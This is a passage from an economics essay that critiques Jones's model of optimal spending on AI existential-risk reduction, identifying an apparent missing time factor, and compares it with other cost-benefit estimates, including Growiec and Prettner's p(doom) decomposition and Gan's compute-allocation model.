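In the baseline case, spending a full year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's would lower it to 0.625%. Jones values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. When the danger arrives in ten years, an average 40-year-old will have lived a quarter of their remaining life. This and discounting lower the value to about 120 years of consumption, or $6.8 million.

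Society should keep spending until the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it saves in expected lives:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

At the baseline, Jones finds that the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one input at a time gives results from 5.9%, if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5%, if society also values one future generation as large as today's population. As spending becomes more effective, the best share rises from 7.2% (ξ = 20%) to 15.8% (ξ = 50%), then falls to 12.5% (ξ = 80%), because a very effective programme soon leaves little risk to remove.

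Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each input from its range and each time calculating the best share of GDP to spend on AI safety. One variant adds the future generation, and another lets δ0 go up to 10%.

| | Baseline | With one future generation | Risk of up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the best shares | 8.1% of GDP | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Runs where the best share is zero | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
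| Runs where it is at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

Every input has a uniform distribution with an upper limit, and the worst loss is the death of everyone alive today (plus one generation in the first variant), so the large numbers don't come from a heavy tail.

### Averaging the best choices

The 8.1% is an average of 10 million answers, each of which would be right for a society that knew all the inputs. A real government has to choose one budget without knowing the inputs, and the best budget can be quite different from that average.

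In Jones's results, the best share to spend is zero if the risk δ0 is 0 and 23.2% if it is 2%. If both values are equally likely, the two shares average 11.6%, which is what a government should expect to spend if it will learn the true risk before it sets the budget. A government that doesn't know δ0 should spend the baseline answer of 15.8%, because expected utility depends on δ0 only through its mean, which is 1%.

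Likewise, in the full simulation under Jones's condition, the single budget with the highest expected utility across all the ranges is about 11% of GDP, compared with the reported average of 8.1%. A government should choose its budget using all the runs at once, and runs with high risk and effective spending count for more because the wrong budget loses more utility in them. So although the best share is zero in a third of the runs, this doesn't mean there is a one-in-three chance that a government should spend nothing.

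### Ten years of safety for one year's cost

The baseline result fails a simple check, in which the programme costs four times as much as it gains. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP and lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points. Since a remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption, the reduction is worth 0.0033 × 120, or 0.4 years of consumption.

The likely cause is a missing factor of T. A period in the model lasts ten years, and Jones treats spending a tenth of the period's income as spending one year's GDP. One unit of income is therefore ten years of income. On that scale a $10 million life is worth 18 units, but Jones enters 180, the figure for a single year. The condition then counts ten years of spending when it calculates the fall in risk, and only one year when it calculates the cost. With both on the same footing, it becomes

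T × u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

where V is now measured in years of consumption and c is consumption per year.

For example, a small programme that spends 1% of GDP a year for ten years costs 0.1 of a year's GDP. At the baseline, it lowers the risk by 0.033 percentage points, which is worth 0.04 of a year's GDP. The first dollar returns about 42 cents, or 44 cents if the analyst also discounts the later years' costs. Each further dollar returns less, so the best budget at the baseline is zero.

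Jones's simpler estimate of 5–10% of income a year avoids this mistake because it spreads the willingness to pay over 10 to 20 years. The same paper also gives a rough estimate of 1.8% of one year's GDP, or 0.18% a year if spread over ten years. This comes from multiplying an elasticity of 0.01 (the percentage fall in risk from 1% more spending), a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years of consumption.

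The condition without T appears in Jones's January 2025 draft, the March version, and Jones's August 2025 slides. A Stanford article by Gilson (2026) still reports the average of just over 8%. Two economists wrote formal discussions of the paper, and neither mentions the problem. One of these, Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, gives the baseline spending as 0.16 × $86,000, or about $14,000 per person. That is the cost for one year, and it would be worth paying if it bought the whole 0.33-point reduction, which is worth about $23,000. But the cost over ten years is $136,000.

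Correcting the condition changes the results as follows:

| Case | Best share of GDP, original condition | Best share, counting every year's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0 |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0 |
| One year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| Risk of 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |
| Baseline plus one future generation | 29.5% | 4.9% |

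With a ten-year period, the correction has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The 15.8% that Jones recommends for a 1% risk is therefore correct for a 10% risk. With the other inputs at their baseline, the first dollar of safety spending breaks even at a risk of about 2.4%.

By a rough calculation, the best level of spending in the corrected model is zero in about 85% of simulated cases, up from 33%, and averages about 0.5% of GDP, down from 8.1%. That average is again a poor guide, this time because it is too high. Across all of Jones's ranges, the first dollar returns 49 cents on average, so the best single budget is zero. The best single budget rises to about 3% of GDP if the model includes the future generation, and to about 4% if the risk can be as high as 10%.

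The shape of the distribution now matters more than it did in the original model. A uniform distribution from 0 to 2% and the lognormal distribution discussed earlier both have a median of 1%, but the lognormal has a higher mean, about 2.6% compared with 1%. Using the lognormal for δ0 raises the average return on the first dollar from 49 cents to $1.27, so some spending becomes worthwhile. The increase comes from risks well above the median, which Jones's range leaves out.

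### How much safety a dollar buys

The model's assumption about effectiveness is a guess, and a pessimistic one by the standards of the field, so the correction doesn't show that AI safety is a bad investment. If spending a full year of US GDP, about $31 trillion, removes half of a 0.5% risk of extinction, the first $1 billion lowers that risk by about 1 in 9 million.

Shulman and Thornley are far more optimistic. They propose a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They expect it to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 400,000 per $1 billion. By their definition, such a catastrophe kills at least five ninths of the population, so the package would save about 190,000 American lives in expectation, worth $1.9 trillion at $10 million each. The benefit is nearly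 five times the cost, so the package would still pass a cost-benefit test if their estimate of its effect were four times too high.

The specialists in the surveys Clatterbuck cites are even more optimistic, with estimates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 per $1 billion.

The table shows how much these figures change the corrected model's results. It keeps Jones's baseline risk of 1%, half of which can be removed, and his assumption that returns diminish exponentially. It counts only American lives, at $6.8 million each, and treats Shulman and Thornley's average rate as the rate for the first $1 billion.

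| Source for effectiveness | Fall in risk from the first $1 billion | Return on the first dollar | Best total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, baseline | 1 in 9 million | $0.26 | Nothing |
| Shulman and Thornley | 1 in 400,000 | $5.80 | $3.5 trillion |
| Specialists, lowest | 1 in 100,000 | $23 | $1.6 trillion |
| Specialists, highest | 1 in 1,000 | $2,300 | $39 billion |

(Jones's return is 26 cents here instead of 42 because the table uses actual GDP. The model treats GDP and consumption as equal, although GDP per person is over 60% higher.)

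With Shulman and Thornley's rate, the best budget is about $350 billion a year, or 1.1% of GDP. This is close to Jones's conclusion that at least 1% of GDP is usually justified, but the $350 billion figure depends on assuming that money is more than 20 times as effective as Jones assumes. With the specialists' highest rate, the best budget is only about $4 billion a year, because the first few tens of billions remove nearly all the removable risk.

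None of these rates is based on a measured effect on extinction risk. Specialists who work on AI safety may overrate their own field, and the best few projects are a poor guide to what the thousandth would achieve. The exponential curve is also a simplifying assumption. The first measures could be cheap and effective and later ones nearly useless, which would make a modest budget much easier to justify than a very large one.

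Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls spending $100 billion, or a third of 1% of GDP, easy to justify. A programme that spent that much every year for ten years would have to lower the risk by 0.043 percentage points to break even, for example from 1% to 0.957%. At the baseline effectiveness, it would lower the risk by only about a quarter of that amount.

One reply to *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), an online summary of Jones's paper, warns that spending $100 billion a year might leave the world worse off, because people working on AI risk often accuse one another of increasing it. Jones's model excludes this possibility by assuming that more spending never raises the risk. Another reply points out that GiveWell's recommended charities save a life for roughly $5,000. For a government that valued lives everywhere equally,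 an AI programme could therefore pass a cost-benefit test and still be a much worse use of money than those charities.

### Objections from economists

Lashkari praises Jones's paper for tackling an important problem despite the lack of data, but questions each part of the framework. During the pandemic, people knew what they gained by staying at home, and they could see the deaths. AI catastrophe is more speculative, and what counts as an investment in safety is less clear. Lashkari suggests climate change as a closer comparison. Its trends are better understood, and the US spends about 0.6–1.2% of GDP on mitigation.

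The risk estimates may also be biased. Lashkari lists several sources of error in survey answers, including the influence of vivid examples and the framing of the questions, and quotes critics of the AI Impacts survey. One critic, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, objects to asking how much people should worry instead of analysing the risks carefully. In the corrected model, the break-even risk of 2.4% lies within the range of expert opinion, so such biases can determine whether any spending appears worthwhile.

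Jones assumes that society develops AI anyway and separately decides how much to spend on safety. Lashkari further objects that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops. A rule that delays a dangerous AI system has a small budget cost but may delay large benefits, and Jones's model doesn't include that loss. Lashkari also asks what private companies get wrong when left alone, since a case for public spending has to identify a harm or benefit that they ignore. Besides maxmin, Lashkari suggests a model in which society learns about the danger over time, like Acemoglu and Lensman's.

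Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, compares the proposed sums with what governments spend on defence against asteroids, another threat that could kill everyone. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Without any defence, the yearly chance of an asteroid killing most Americans is about 2.4 in a million.
2. US spending, which Chevalier puts generously at $3 billion, may have halved that chance. Over ten years, this lowers the risk by 1.2 in 100,000.
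3. With 340 million Americans, that saves about 4,000 lives in expectation.
4. The implied price is about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model.

Chevalier offers several explanations. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may misunderstand small probabilities. One country's protection also benefits others, so each has a reason to let others pay. Only the United States and Europe spend meaningful amounts on protection against asteroids, and the incentives for AI are worse because countries that ignore the danger can profit from faster development.

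The low price implied by asteroid spending doesn't show that the VSL is wrong for extinction, because a small group of officials sets such budgets, as Millner pointed out in reply to Nordhaus. In a 2023 poll that Chevalier cites, 60% of Americans said that tracking dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA. But asteroid spending does show that a favourable calculation is not enough to secure funding. Serious work on deflecting large asteroids began ten years after the law that required NASA to find them.

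### When safety competes with growth

If the cost of safety includes giving up some of AI's benefits, the analyst has to value those benefits. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers a choice between developing AI, which raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone, and leaving it alone. If life with AI is worth A and life without it is worth B, society should accept any risk below

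1 − B ÷ A

How much extinction risk from AI a person would accept depends mostly on their risk aversion. Jones reports that someone with logarithmic utility (relative risk aversion of 1) would accept a 33% risk. With risk aversion of 2 or 3, the limit drops to 2% or less, because people who are already comfortable gain little from being much richer. But if AI also halves the death rate by curing diseases, someone with risk aversion of 3 would accept a risk of around 25%, because for a person who cares only about their own survival, dying of cancer is as bad as being killed by AI.

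This result strengthens the case against safety measures that delay cures, but it depends on treating a death from extinction as no worse than any other death. Anyone who also cares about future generations, or about humanity's survival for its own sake, would accept much less risk.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, extend this approach to an AI that takes over the economy and may turn against human interests later. They break the probability of doom into four parts: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (p1), that it takes over decision-making (p2), that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (p3), and, if they don't, that it cannot correct its goals when they later turn out to be harmful (p4). The total is

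p(doom) = p1 × p2 × [p3 + (1 − p3) × p4]

Growiec and Prettner illustrate nine views of the future by choosing values that roughly match well-known people's estimates, with totals from 0.01% to 95%. They do not intend these as forecasts, and they warn against attributing the four inputs to those people.

This breakdown shows why the total risk alone is not enough to choose a policy. If all four probabilities are 50%, the total is about 19%. Halving the chance of a takeover would lower the total by nine percentage points, but halving the chance of harmful goals at the start would lower it by only three, because many systems that began with good goals would still develop harmful ones later.

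Growiec and Prettner assume that the economy grows by 1.75% a year without an AI takeover. After a takeover, growth could approach 20–30% a year, the historical growth rate of computing power. They value these futures with relative risk aversion from 0.7 to 2 and discount rates from 0.2% to 5% a year. Utility falls to zero at extinction, so the loss is limited to the value of the future people would otherwise have had.

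In some versions, the benefit of growth has no limit. Suppose people consume 20 times the minimum needed to survive and discount the future by 1% a year. With logarithmic utility, a planner would accept a 79% risk of immediate extinction to raise growth from 1.75% to 20%. With risk aversion of 2, utility can never exceed a fixed ceiling, and people with 20 times the minimum are already at 95% of it. Even unlimited wealth, starting tomorrow, would then justify a risk of no more than 1.8%. The choice of utility function therefore determines whether the best gains have a limit, as it did for the worst losses in Weitzman's model.

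Growiec and Prettner prefer values of risk aversion above 1, which fit most of the estimates they cite. They conclude that even a low risk of catastrophe justifies substantial investment in safety, and that society may do better not to build AI that poses this risk if it can't remove the risk. They also find a large willingness to pay for safety when utility has no ceiling.

Unlike Jones, they include dangers that continue after AI arrives. These can add up to a large loss even when the risk in any one year is small. With a discount rate of 1% and constant wellbeing, a 1% annual chance of extinction halves the value of the future, as a one-off 50% risk would.

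However, their result can't replace Jones's as an estimate of the right budget, because it measures what a planner would pay to eliminate the risk, and no available programme does that. Without an estimate of how much risk each dollar removes, a large willingness to pay doesn't show how much society should spend, or whether it should spend anything.

| | Shulman and Thornley | Jones | Growiec and Prettner |
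|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 1.85% a decade, of which AI is part | 0 to 2%, once | 0.01% to 95%, by scenario |
| Treatment of uncertainty | Single estimates | Uniform distributions | Separate scenarios |
| People not yet born | Left out | Left out of the baseline | Included, with discounting |
| Effectiveness of spending | At least 0.1 points for under $400 billion | Half the removable risk for a year's GDP | Not estimated |
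| Conclusion | The package is worthwhile | At least 1% of GDP in most cases | Invest much more, or don't build such AI |

None of the three estimates uses a heavy-tailed distribution for losses. Jones and Shulman and Thornley base the benefit on preventing deaths among people alive today, so the size of the population limits it. Growiec and Prettner treat extinction as the end of utility. All three get large numbers by multiplying a risk of a few per cent or less by the value of a whole population or its future.

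### How long the danger lasts

Jones's range of 5 to 20 years looks long compared with some recent forecasts. Growiec and Prettner list predicted arrival dates for transformative AI from 2027 to 2047, with a median of 2032 on the forecasting site Metaculus in April 2026. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When AI development proceeds at full speed in that scenario, AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top human experts in only 18 months, and most of the danger falls in that period.

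In the corrected model, a shorter period of danger raises the value of the first dollar only slightly. The baseline return rises from 42 cents for ten years to 52 cents for five years and 59 cents for 18 months, mainly because people would have more life left to lose. The best yearly budget changes much more, reaching 47% of GDP with a 10% risk and 18 months to act. Nobody could hire and train enough researchers to use that money, so the result mostly reflects the model's lack of a limit on how fast spending can produce knowledge.

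Gan's model includes such a limit. An AI company divides its computing power among developing more capable systems, researching safety, and serving customers. Safety research builds knowledge that lowers the risk in every later month, so it is most valuable early. Developing new systems more slowly gives that knowledge more time to accumulate, but it also prolongs exposure to existing dangerous systems.

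The scenario starts with 5% of computing power going to safety, 50% to capability research and 45% to customers. Gan then supposes that customers give up services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If the freed computing power goes to safety research, mostly at the start, an initial 75% probability of catastrophe falls to 51%, and an initial 25% probability falls to 14%. Gan presents these figures as consequences of the scenario, not as estimates of the actual risk.

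Catastrophe in Gan's model means a permanent loss of human control, which might not kill anyone, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) doesn't apply directly. But the results show how much the conclusion depends on how effective safety measures are. In Gan's model, losing two months of services lowers risk by 11 points, a far better return than anything in Jones's model, where spending a whole year's GDP lowers it by a quarter of a point.

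### What society spends now

According to Gilson, Jones can't say exactly what the right budget is but thinks it is far larger than current spending. Gilson puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Impatient_Longtermist puts it at $290 billion and describes safety as underfunded by a factor of more than 1,000, which implies current spending of less than $290 million a year.

The figure is only a rough guide because it depends on what counts as safety work. Companies fund much research themselves, and some of it makes their systems both safer and more capable. Gan notes that outsiders find it hard to tell safety research from capability research. Pledges are also easier to find than records of actual spending. In 2023 OpenAI pledged that over four years it would use a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then for research on controlling superhuman AI. Growiec and Prettner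 say the team behind that effort has been dismantled. A group of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio has called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

If current spending is about $290 million a year, Shulman and Thornley's effectiveness figure implies a budget about 1,200 times as large, and the specialists' highest rate implies one about 13 times as large. With Jones's own inputs and the corrected condition, even current spending would be too much. The three budgets assume the same 1% risk and the same value of life, and differ only in how much they assume each dollar reduces the risk.

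The 15.8% in the original paper is also far larger than all investment in AI, which Lashkari put at about 1% of US GDP when discussing the paper. Public spending has not moved towards any of these targets. Chevalier noted in September 2025 that Congress and the President had maintained the asteroid defence budget for 2026 while cutting spending on AI risk.
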